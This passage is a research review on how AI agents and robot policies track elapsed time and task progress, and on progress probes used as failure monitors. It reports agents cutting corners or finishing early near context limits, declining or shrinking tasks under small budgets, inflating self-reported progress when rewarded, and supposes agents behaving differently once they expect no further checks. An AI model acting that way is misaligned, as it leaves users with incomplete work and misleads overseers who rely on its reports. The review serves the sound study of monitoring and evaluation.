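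The models could still rank tasks whose durations were far apart, and on randomly chosen pairs they nearly always picked the task that took longer. Garikaparthi then selected 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 picked the longer task in only two. This suggests that GPT-5 relies on apparent difficulty to compare durations, which works for most pairs. But the sample is small, and in four of the 11 pairs the durations differed by less than 8%, so even a good forecaster could get them wrong.

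The *AgentTime* agents did better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared their forecasts with separate runs of the same 222 tasks that had no requested duration:

| Agent | Median forecast | Median run time | Typical factor off | Forecasts that were too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 | 83% |

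Some of the improvement may come from longer runs. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times, because the answers took longer, which brought the actual durations closer to the model's human-scale forecasts. The *AgentTime* agents all worked at maximum effort, on tasks that often took many minutes.

A model that makes nearly the same guess for every task can also seem to forecast well if its runs happen to take about that long. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild programs from their compiled versions. Both models forecast roughly 90 minutes for most tasks. Opus's runs averaged 85 minutes, so its forecasts seemed accurate. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long.

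The newer models' forecasts rise nearly in proportion to the actual run times. However, the full task set mixes exam questions with long software projects, so a model could produce much of this pattern by recognising only the type of task.

### Judging how much time has passed

Agents can accurately say how long a run took if the transcript contains time information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked about finished runs on 23 tasks, and Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. The models did about as well when given only a replay of the transcript and no tools. When the researchers removed time stamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6.

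These figures overstate the effect of the time cues, because the step that removed them also removed the models' reasoning. Ten of the 23 tasks were exam questions, where most of the run is reasoning, so the shortened transcripts showed little of what had happened. Without those questions, the typical errors were factors of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable.

Agents may judge how long they have been running by the length of the transcript. In an earlier set of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events correlated with run time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports correlated slightly less well, at 0.86 and 0.48. An event count is an internal signal of a kind, but it would not change during a long wait for a single command.

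The models Garikaparthi tested had no time stamps to read. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for answers that took 19. These overestimates, by factors of 5.2 and 1.7, are in the same range as the newer models' errors without time cues. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that the newer models estimate durations better without such cues. They do seem better at finding and using written evidence of time.

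*Discrete Minds*, from June 2025, found a similar difference between models of that period. Wang and colleagues showed six open models two chatbot answers and asked which had taken longer to generate. When the prompt gave no times but said the speed was constant, the models picked the longer answer in 67% to 92% of cases. The researchers then added token counts, along with time stamps that contradicted the lengths. The four models without extended reasoning, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, followed the time stamps in 13% to 49% of cases. The two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, did so in 94% and 99% of cases. None of the models had generated the answers, so the experiment tests how they infer time from a description.

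A model can also receive the time through its activations instead of its prompt. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small module that scales and shifts the activations of Qwen2.5-3B according to the number of seconds elapsed. The model then chose actions, such as refreshing expired stored data. It was right 93% of the time with the correct value, 55% with no value and 33% with values shuffled between examples, so it relied on the supplied time even when that time was wrong. A version trained to read the time in the prompt reached 99%. Siavoshian and colleagues stress that their model does not itself measure time.

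Zhang and An ran their robot's time stamps at 1.5 times normal speed. Nobody has reported doing the same with the clock in the environment of an agent like Astra. If Astra relies on that clock, it should stop working on a one-hour request after 40 real minutes.

### Changing plans before a deadline

An agent may know the time and still not act on it. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, including salary, bonus, holidays and start date. Each message used up simulated speaking time, at 150 words per minute. The main results, from January 2026, are for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time:

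| Limit | Time information | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 360 seconds | The limit, stated once at the start | 4% |
| 240 to 360 seconds | The limit, plus the seconds left at every turn | 32% |
| 5 to 9 messages | No clock needed | 98–100% |

The model could evidently negotiate, and it had enough turns to do so. With the time limit stated once, the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and under a limit of six or seven messages they almost always reached a deal. They also had the speaking rate, so they could have estimated most of the elapsed time from the transcript, which averaged 627 words, or about 250 seconds of speech.

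Either the agents did not make this estimate or they did not act on it. Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the countdown with an identical reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that the agents should act with urgency. The agents reached even more deals with this reminder than with the countdown, although the reminder did not include the time remaining. The countdown may therefore have helped partly by prompting the agents to settle.

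In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested an instruction to work out the elapsed and remaining time before every move. The figures are again the share of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Limit stated once | Told to track time | Seconds left shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

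GPT-5.1-chat-latest could apparently track time well enough to benefit from doing so, but did not do it unprompted. But the instruction also draws attention to the deadline, so it may work partly in the same way as the urgency reminder. Repeating the total limit at every turn had a smaller effect, raising this model's rate from 2.3% to 6.7%.

The effect of showing the time varied across models and was statistically significant in five of ten configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals with or without the countdown, so its results provide little evidence about how it handles time. GPT-5 wrote so much reasoning that its negotiations averaged only about 2.5 messages.

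Small models can fail at the earlier step of comparing a stated time with a stated deadline. In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, Marín (2025) asked models, for example, whether a team can still meet a 20-minute limit if the alert came 25 minutes ago. Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Phi-3-mini answered every question correctly in a conversational format, but in a structured yes-or-no format their accuracy fell to 62.5%, 37.5% and 75%, respectively.

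These results are weak evidence. There were only eight scenarios, and the second format used a stricter rule for extracting answers, which may explain part of the drop. Marín also reports 0% accuracy for two models that answered yes every time, although yes was the right answer in half of the scenarios.

Some models of the same period did adjust their reasoning to a visible countdown. In a game by Wang and colleagues, a model had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every token of reasoning used up time. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as time ran down. They did not do this in a version without a time limit. Qwen2.5-72B, whose reasoning was short from the start, wrote about the same amount throughout. The game displayed the seconds left at every step, so the models did not have to keep track of time themselves.

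Shorter reasoning has a drawback when the hardest cases need the most time. Barazandeh and colleagues studied this in simulated laboratory decisions, where a model must accept or reject a sample and the system rejects it automatically if the answer is late. In their example, half of the answers arrive on time and improve on automatic rejection by 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have improved on it by 0.35. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average improvement across all answers gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

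They found the same pattern in 1,200 decisions by Claude Haiku 5.5. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time. This shows how much value a model can lose if it does not adapt to a deadline. However, the prompts had allowed 60 seconds and the researchers applied the shorter deadline afterwards, so Haiku had no reason to answer faster.

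The newest models adapt to much longer deadlines, but they use different shares of the time allowed. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with limits of 4 to 18 hours and no score at which the work counts as finished. It also tested six models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of every limit, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%.

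Fable 5.2's run time grew almost in proportion to the limit, unlike Fable 5.1's in *AgentTime*. Fable 5.2 may be better at adjusting its run time to a limit, but the tasks probably matter too, since Fable 5.1 also responded much more to the requested time when the work was open-ended. Using the whole limit was most valuable when time was short. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at limits of up to one eighth of the full limit, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit.

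A time limit can affect an agent even when the agent finishes well before it. On the aircraft task, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when the prompt gave it eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

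Cole and colleagues conclude that Opus reads its deadline early and paces its work to fit. Opus could do this without tracking elapsed time, by deciding at the start how many designs to try and stopping after that many.

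## What agents know about where they are in a run

An agent that paces its work to a deadline in its prompt, as Opus 5.5 seems to do, is using a fact about its own run. This is a form of *situational awareness*, which means a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in, and its use of that knowledge. A spontaneous progress signal could contribute to situational awareness, but only if four things are true of the same agent:

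1. The signal exists, so a probe can read it from the activations.
2. It stays accurate in unfamiliar settings, such as runs with long pauses.
3. It affects what the agent does.
4. The agent connects it to facts about its run, such as a limit or an approaching end.

Suppose a coding agent has used 150,000 of the 200,000 tokens it can hold. A signal that tracks only the number used is not enough for the agent to conclude that it should save its work soon. The agent also needs to know the limit and what happens when it reaches it.

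There is plenty of evidence that such signals exist, but it is less clear whether they stay accurate. The count in Zhang and An's robot policy became inaccurate during pauses, and one of the three progress probes on reasoning models did worse than a constant guess on long traces. The best evidence that a model uses such a signal comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line of text, but the model can use that count without any information about its run. No published experiment seems to have traced an internal signal to an agent's plans for the end of a run. The evidence also comes from very different systems, so it does not show that any single agent meets all four conditions.

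An agent can also know its position without any spontaneous signal, by reading a message from its software such as "50,000 tokens left". Most reports from deployed agents involve a visible count like this.

### Dates, tests and position in a run

An agent can know the date without knowing its position in a run. If it sees a time stamp of 3 p.m. on 5 December, it can work out the elapsed time only if it knows that it started at 1 p.m., and the time remaining only if it also knows the limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko similarly distinguish benchmarks about when an event happened from their own questions about how long an agent's run takes.

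Recognising a test is also different from knowing how far a run has got. An agent might recognise a test from the opening message without knowing how long it will last, or track its remaining tokens accurately without knowing whether anyone is evaluating it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some features that can reveal a test, such as evaluation jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges, but none of these shows the agent's position in the run.

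Benchmarks for situational awareness have mostly tested what models know about their identity and context. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the best-known one, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), in 2024. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), SAD tests whether models can report facts about themselves, recognise their own writing and identify their deployment context. In one part, models judge whether a text comes from an evaluation or from real use. Researchers still use it to study test recognition, for example in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026).

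The more recent *AwarenessBench* (2026) adapts SAD's questions about a model's stage of development, asking the model to tell training, evaluation and deployment apart. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) defines five levels of situational awareness, from recognising oneself as an AI to predicting one's own behaviour, but none explicitly includes position in a run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that for an agent in the middle of a task, situational awareness includes knowing how much time is left, but they asked their agents to estimate elapsed time only after the runs had ended.

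Even the established tests of situational awareness are hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for this ability as conflicted. A model that recognises a public benchmark may simply have memorised it, and scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

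Failures are ambiguous too. Google DeepMind tested whether models would discover and exploit hidden constraints on their deployment, and the models did not do so reliably. An external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), argues that a model could fail such a task because it lacks persistence or uses tools badly, so the failures are only weak evidence that the models lack situational awareness. A test that hid a limit on the length of a run would have the same problem.

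### Agents that track their context window

Most first-hand reports about an agent's position in a run concern the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can refer to at once, including its own output. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, has a window of 200,000 tokens. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described the model as the first to be aware of its own context window.

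According to Fortune (2025), Cognition's researchers saw Sonnet 4.5 summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared its context limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this early finishing "context anxiety", a name for the behaviour that implies nothing about feelings. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) adds, from Cognition's account, that the model wrote its thoughts and observations to files. The model still raised Devin's scores on complete tasks by 12%, according to Cognition's *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025).

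Sonnet 4.5 did not have to count its tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the company's API writes the size of the context window into the model's instructions and updates the count after each tool call (for example, 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left). If Devin's copy of the model received these updates, it finished too early despite having the right number, either because it responded badly to that number or because it relied on a worse estimate of its own.

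An engineer at Anthropic saw the same behaviour while building a harness for long coding projects. The engineer compared two ways of dealing with a full context window. *Compaction* replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A *reset* starts a fresh agent with an empty window and a written handover. With Sonnet 4.5, compaction alone was not enough.

This is weak evidence that the agent was responding to more than the number of tokens in its window, since compaction frees up space and should otherwise have stopped the rushing. Perhaps the summary showed the agent that it was deep into a long job. The engineer published no measurements that could test this.

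Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that with Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, runs no longer finished early and the resets became unnecessary. Opus 4.5 may have handled the limit better. But it may never have received a countdown, since Anthropic does not list it among the models that get automatic token updates.

Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms, and its newer models do not get these updates by default. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model still occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over, or trims its work. This happens most often when the harness displays the number of tokens remaining. Anthropic advises developers to hide the number or tell the model that it has ample room.

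Among the developers' reports, this is the best evidence that visible text triggers early finishing, although Anthropic does not give rates with and without a countdown. The same guide describes another early stop, deep into a session, in which the model announces its next step and ends its turn without taking it. The guide does not connect these stops to any limit, so an early stop is weak evidence that an agent is tracking how much room it has left.

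In a September 2026 investigation, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite, Von Arx and colleagues report that some agents apparently tried to learn when their runs would end. An agent that has to look for this information probably has no reliable internal estimate of it.

### An internal clock, visible text or a tool

An agent that finishes near its limit could be using an internal signal, a countdown in its input, or a tool such as a clock, and its behaviour looks the same in each case. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found time cues in every transcript they examined, and many of the agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Reports that an agent finished on time rarely contain enough detail to rule these sources out.

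An agent's explanation for stopping does not establish whether it knows how far it is into a run. If it writes that it is running low on context, it may be repeating a number it has just read, or giving a reason that often accompanies stopping in its training data.

Case reports also lack a comparison group. Developers notice the runs that end too early, but they seldom say how many equally long runs continued normally. The switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 is the closest comparison, but it changed the model and may also have changed the visible countdown.

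Faulty countdowns are closer to an experiment. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets a developer set a token budget for a whole task and shows the model a running count of the tokens left. Only new text counts against the budget, even though the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every request. In Anthropic's example, an agent uses 19,000 of its 100,000 tokens over three requests, so 81,000 remain. A program that counted everything it sent and received would count about 36,000 tokens. If it passed that figure on, the model would see only about 64,000 remaining.

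Anthropic warns that an error of this kind causes Claude to wrap up earlier than it needs to. Zhang and An's robot likewise pressed its button too early when its time stamps ran fast. In both cases the behaviour follows the displayed quantity rather than the true one, though Anthropic gives no data for its warning.

A controlled experiment would start several copies of an agent from the same transcript, halfway through the context window, with no access to a clock. The experimenter would show each copy the correct number of remaining tokens, a much smaller number, or no number, and change nothing else. An agent that relies on the displayed number should finish early when it is small.

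The experimenter could then test whether the agent responds to length itself by adding a long stretch of irrelevant text to the transcripts of some copies without a display, leaving the state of the task unchanged. If those copies finished sooner than the rest, the agent would probably be responding to the length of its context, and it would be worth looking for the signal in its activations. If they did not, there would be little reason to suspect an internal countdown.

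### Why the expected end matters

An agent that does not know its token limit can lose work when it runs out. If it has a task budget, it can use its last tokens to summarise its findings and report its progress instead of stopping in the middle of an action. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends that an agent save its progress before the context window refreshes, so that a fresh session can continue from the notes, test results and history of code changes. In both cases the agent needs to know roughly how many tokens it has left, and a visible count is more reliable for this than any internal signal found so far.

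The agent also needs to know what happens when it reaches the limit. The same guide suggests telling the model that its context will be compacted automatically, so it can keep working and should not stop early. This message doesn't change the number of remaining tokens, only what happens when they run out. If the message changes when the agent stops, the agent is combining a quantity with a fact about its run, as the last of the four conditions requires. But both pieces of information come from text, so the result would not show whether the agent has a spontaneous signal.

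The concern is that an agent could behave differently depending on when it expects the run to end. Sonnet 4.5's cutting of corners is a mild example. A limit can also change behaviour from the start. Anthropic warns that Claude may decline a task or sharply reduce its scope if the token budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding.

More seriously, an agent might behave well while it expects further checks and differently once it expects none. None of the developers' reports describes this. A language agent trained under fixed budgets might still learn a simpler version without any strategic reasoning, by forming special habits for its last few steps, as Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot did.

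Ordinary testing could miss such habits. A one-hour test does not show how an agent behaves in the twentieth hour of a run, and a test with a visible countdown may not predict how the agent behaves when deployed without one. Testers could give an agent the same task under several limits, with and without a countdown, and examine its final actions separately from its overall score.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call control over run time dual-use because it makes agents easier to direct but also lets an agent treat the length of its run as something to investigate. They caution that neither finishing early nor sleeping until the time is up is evidence that an agent is evading its monitors. In their view, researchers still need to test whether such behaviour predicts how an agent acts under oversight.

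## Using progress readings to monitor agents

A progress signal could help people supervise an agent even if the agent doesn't use it. Suppose a robot usually needs 200 steps to put a pear on a plate. If its activations after 150 steps still look like those of a robot that has barely started, something has probably gone wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this idea to turn their progress probe for π0.5 into an alarm.

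### An alarm for stalled progress

The alarm compares the probe's reading with a schedule. Let τ(t) be the fraction of the task that the probe reads as remaining at step t, and let E[T] be the average length of normal runs with the same instruction. A run that is on schedule has 1 − t/E[T] left to do, so

V(t) = τ(t) − (1 − t/E[T])

measures how far the robot is behind. The alarm goes off the first time V exceeds a threshold.

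If E[T] = 200 and the threshold is 0.2, a robot that works on schedule for 50 steps and then stalls has 0.75 of the task remaining. V then rises by 0.005 per step and passes 0.2 just after step 90. The delay between the stall and this crossing is the threshold times E[T], which is 40 steps here, no matter when the stall begins.

Slow but healthy runs also set off the alarm. In a steady run of 300 steps, the probe reads 0.5 at step 150, when the scheduled value is 0.25, so V is 0.25. The alarm has already gone off by then, just after step 120. With this threshold, any steady run longer than 240 steps causes a false alarm before it ends.

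The formula also has a built-in timeout. As long as the reading is not negative, V is at least t/E[T] − 1, so the alarm goes off just after step 240 at the latest, whatever the activations contain. The probe is therefore useful only for what it detects sooner or more reliably than a timer would.

### Tests with disturbed images

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the alarm on six simulated tasks. They recorded 300 normal runs and 3,600 in which they altered the camera images starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and continuing to the end. They added random noise, shifted the colours, blurred the images, or covered parts of the view with black squares. The policy had to act on the altered images.

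They scored each detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen disturbed run a higher score than a randomly chosen normal run. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A run's score was the highest V it reached. They also scored each of the policy's decisions separately.

The strongest competing method was SAFE-MLP, a small network from *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025). It learns from labelled examples of good and bad runs, so in this test it trained on disturbed runs, whereas the progress alarm used only normal ones. SAFE-LSTM is a recurrent version of SAFE-MLP.

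| Detector | Unseen tasks, per decision | Unseen tasks, per episode | Unseen disturbances, per decision | Unseen disturbances, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress alarm | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.960 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.641 | 0.857 |

For the unseen tasks, the detectors were trained on three tasks and tested on the other three. For the unseen disturbances, the SAFE detectors were trained on two kinds and tested on the other two. The progress alarm did best on the unseen disturbances, but unfamiliarity does not seem to explain SAFE-MLP's lower score, because its per-episode score was even lower, at 0.859, on the disturbances it had trained on.

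Elapsed time alone might explain part of the alarm's success. For colour shifts and black squares, the alarm scored 0.750 and 0.802 per decision, respectively, but about 0.95 per episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate until the failure becomes obvious. But a disturbed robot that never finishes also runs for longer, and V grows with time even if the progress reading is useless. Elapsed time could also explain the result on unseen tasks. Probes trained on three tasks predicted progress poorly on the other tasks on average, yet an alarm built on such probes still scored 0.851. The researchers did not compare the alarm with a plain timer.

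The disturbances also alter the images that the probe depends on. Blur could keep the reading from falling even while the robot was still advancing, because it hides the scene from the probe. Blurring the images from successful runs afterward and running the probe on them would show how large this effect is.

It is also unclear how well the alarm detects failure. The paper describes the per-episode test as flagging success or failure, but the test compares disturbed runs with normal ones, and a robot can succeed despite a colour shift.

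### Predicting the outcome instead

Many monitors predict whether a run will succeed, which is different from measuring its progress. A robot starting an easy task may have a 95% chance of success with all of the work still to do. Another robot, holding a slipping pear just above the plate, may have 5% of the work left and an even chance of dropping the pear. An outcome predictor should warn about the second robot, but a progress alarm would not go off for either, because both runs are on schedule.

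SAFE-MLP turns the policy's final-layer activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up over the run. Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones, so the only labels it requires are whether each run succeeded or failed. Gu and colleagues tested SAFE-MLP on three robot policies. On unseen tasks in simulation, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Its score of 0.917 in the test by Bhardwaj and colleagues is not comparable, because that test measured how well it detected disturbed images. The total also grows with the length of a run, so if failed runs last longer than successful ones, elapsed time alone can help SAFE-MLP tell them apart.

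Gu and colleagues use successful runs to set the threshold. They choose a share α, such as 10%, and set the threshold at each step so that at most this share of new successful runs should ever cross it. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the old ones.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while flagging every run would have scored 0.73. Adding runs with visual changes and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same change raised SAFE's score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for flagging every run. These scores are averages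 over nine values of α, so a well-chosen threshold might do better.

A detector can rank steps very well and still give too many warnings. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) trained a linear probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure in episodes where a black rectangle covered part of the robot's view. Within failed runs, the probe separated the steps just before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. But it averaged 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode. The share of time spent under warning implies that these episodes lasted about 380 steps, or roughly one warning every 115 steps. At ten steps per second, that would be more than 300 warnings an hour. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes, but there were far more warnings than failures.

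This probe may be detecting something close to elapsed time. The steps before a failure come late in an episode, and if Mahato and Ren's software logged no specific error, it recorded the time limit as the moment of failure. If every failure were a timeout at the same step, a step counter would have an AUROC of 1. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be responding to task progress. They tested it on the same tasks and starting positions that it was trained on. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image jittered.

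Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for signs of failure inside π0.5. The most useful sign was how confidently a probe could read the direction of the robot's next movement. Low confidence could reflect indecision in the policy, which is again different from a lack of progress.

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) use "temporal concepts" to mean signals of success and failure at each step of a language agent's task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to carry out tasks in two text-based simulators, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. To label a step, they had the agent finish the task several times from that point and averaged the final rewards, which estimates the step's value without discounting. They then trained a linear probe to separate promising steps from failing ones.

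Each step number had its own probe, so elapsed time cannot explain the results. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, from 50% to 100% on new kinds, and from 60% to 95% on ALFWorld. The samples were probably small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases per probe.

A monitor can predict whether an agent will succeed without access to its activations. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) use an ordinary text-embedding model to convert an agent's actions and the responses it gets into vectors. Their network, Precog-RM, compares a new run with a few earlier successes and failures on the same task. During a run, it can abstain until its confidence is high enough. On a customer-service benchmark, its confidence reached 90% before the end in 45% of runs, and the prediction was correct in 84% of those, so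 it was somewhat overconfident. On a medical benchmark, its early predictions were close to chance. Such a monitor suits tasks that agents repeat many times rather than one-off projects, because it needs earlier runs for comparison.

### What a progress alarm can miss

A progress alarm does not go off if the robot does the wrong task at a normal speed. The π0.5 alarm uses the layer-0 probe, whose readings depend little on the instruction, so a robot that delivers a pear when asked for an apple would appear to be on schedule. The layer-10 probe's readings do depend on the instruction, but its typical error is larger than the threshold in the example.

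Pauses can cause both false alarms and missed failures. π0.5 has no memory, so its reading should stay the same while the robot waits. If a person's hand blocks the way for 60 steps, V rises by 0.3 and the alarm goes off, although nothing is wrong. In a policy with memory, the reading might advance during the pause. If the reading followed the clock exactly, τ(t) would equal 1 − t/E[T] and V would stay at zero, even for a robot that never moved. V might have looked normal for Zhang and An's robots until they pressed the button too early.

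Mistakes are a further difficulty, because the probe was trained only on successful demonstrations. The alarm can therefore be built without collecting failures, but no training example shows what the reading should be after an error. Gu and colleagues show a run in which OpenVLA missed its grasp but still went on to the placing motion. SAFE, which was trained on failures, flagged the run. If a progress probe follows the arm and ignores the object, its reading would keep falling as if the grasp had succeeded.

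E[T] is the hardest quantity to supply for language agents. An agent's own forecast is a poor substitute, since even the best forecaster in *AgentTime* was typically off by a factor of 2.6. If the forecast is one hour and the work takes 2.6 hours, a steady run sets off the alarm after 20 minutes. With a 2.6-hour forecast for one hour of work, the alarm takes 31 minutes to detect a stall. A monitor could avoid E[T] by comparing the current reading with the one from half an hour earlier. Someone would still have to decide how long an agent may go without progress, for instance while it waits for a test to finish.

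### Rewarding a policy for its reading

A reading that works on a finished policy may stop working if developers train the policy to improve that reading. If they reward the policy whenever τ falls, it could get the reward by working faster. It could also move its arm to where the arm usually ends up, or shift its activations along the probe's direction and change nothing else. The last option may be easy, since the earlier edit to the layer-0 reading left the readings on later layers unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues never used the probe to train the policy, so their scores don't show whether the reading would still work after such training.

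The closest evidence comes from language agents that state their progress in words. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, trained agents to give a percentage before each action. In one variant, the stated percentage was the reward for that step, so the agent could increase its reward by writing higher numbers. Compared with agents that reported progress but were not rewarded for it, average success rose in four combinations of model and task and fell in two, with changes from −12.9 to +6.0 percentage points. Rewarding the stated percentage evidently does not always lower success, but success rates alone do not show whether the agents kept reporting their progress honestly, which monitoring depends on.

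Their main method leaves less room for inflated reports. After each episode, the agent re-estimates its progress at each step, knowing how the task ended, and its reward depends on these estimates. Average success rose by 5.8 to 17.5 points. A monitor can't use such estimates, because the outcome is unknown while the agent is working.

The baseline agents' running reports would have been poor monitors even without this pressure. The reported percentages averaged at most 1.9 points higher in runs that later succeeded than in runs that failed. In the smallest model, they rose almost linearly with the step number (R² of 0.97) whether or not the run succeeded, so the agent was in effect reporting how many steps it had taken.

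During training, Gill and colleagues stopped a run once Precog-RM predicted its outcome with enough confidence, and used the predicted outcome as the agent's reward. Ordinary training raised the success rate on test tasks from 20.8% to 35.0%. The rate reached 35.6% with the most cautious use of predictions but only 28.3% with the most aggressive, so wrong predictions can weaken training.

It is harder to tell whether the agents also learned to look successful to the predictor. Late in training, their average reward was between 0.29 and 0.37, compared with 0.30 under ordinary training, although five of the six settings did worse on the test. Gill and colleagues take the similar rewards as a sign that the predictions did not bias training, but inflated predictions could produce the same pattern. For runs that continued to the end, comparing predictions with true outcomes both early and late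 in training would help settle this.

### What a trial on long-running agents would have to measure

A trial on language agents that work for hours would first have to establish when each failed run went wrong. This can be long before the run ends, because an agent can spend ten hours building on a mistake it made in the first hour. Reviewers could mark the first serious error without seeing the monitor's readings. Researchers could check those marks with the method Kaur and colleagues use to label steps, which is to restart the agent several times from saved points and find where its chance of success drops sharply.

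The warning time is the interval between the alarm and the last moment when stepping in would have saved the run. Gu and colleagues instead report how much of a failed run has passed at the first alarm, and if no alarm sounds, they count the whole run. This measure combines late alarms with missing ones, which a trial should report separately.

Warnings can also come early by chance. In one of Mahato and Ren's tests with a covered view, the average lead time was 182 steps, although the probe had learned to recognise only the last 20. It gave about ten warnings per episode, so some were bound to come early.

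False alarms should be measured per hour of healthy work, since runs differ so much in length. If 10% of healthy one-hour runs had a false alarm, and every hour carried the same independent risk, 88% of healthy 20-hour runs would have at least one. The problem is worse because failures are rare. Suppose a company's agents work for 1,000 hours and five runs go wrong. A monitor that catches four of the five, and gives one false alarm every ten hours, produces about 104 alarms, of which four are real. The staff who check them may soon stop taking them seriously.

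Experimenters should also compare the monitor with simpler methods, such as a timer, a token count, the agent's own statements and a predictor that reads only the transcript. If one of these does as well, there is little reason to read activations. The test runs should include long waits for a command, redundant checking, efficient work on the wrong task, and projects that are going well but take much longer than expected. Experimenters should set the thresholds beforehand on separate runs and test the monitor on tasks that were not used to develop it.

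Once a person intervenes in a flagged run, nobody can tell whether the agent would have recovered without help. Experimenters could let a random half of the flagged runs continue in a sandbox and have a person step in on the rest. The first group would show how many alarms were false, and the difference in success between the groups would show whether the warnings came early enough to help.
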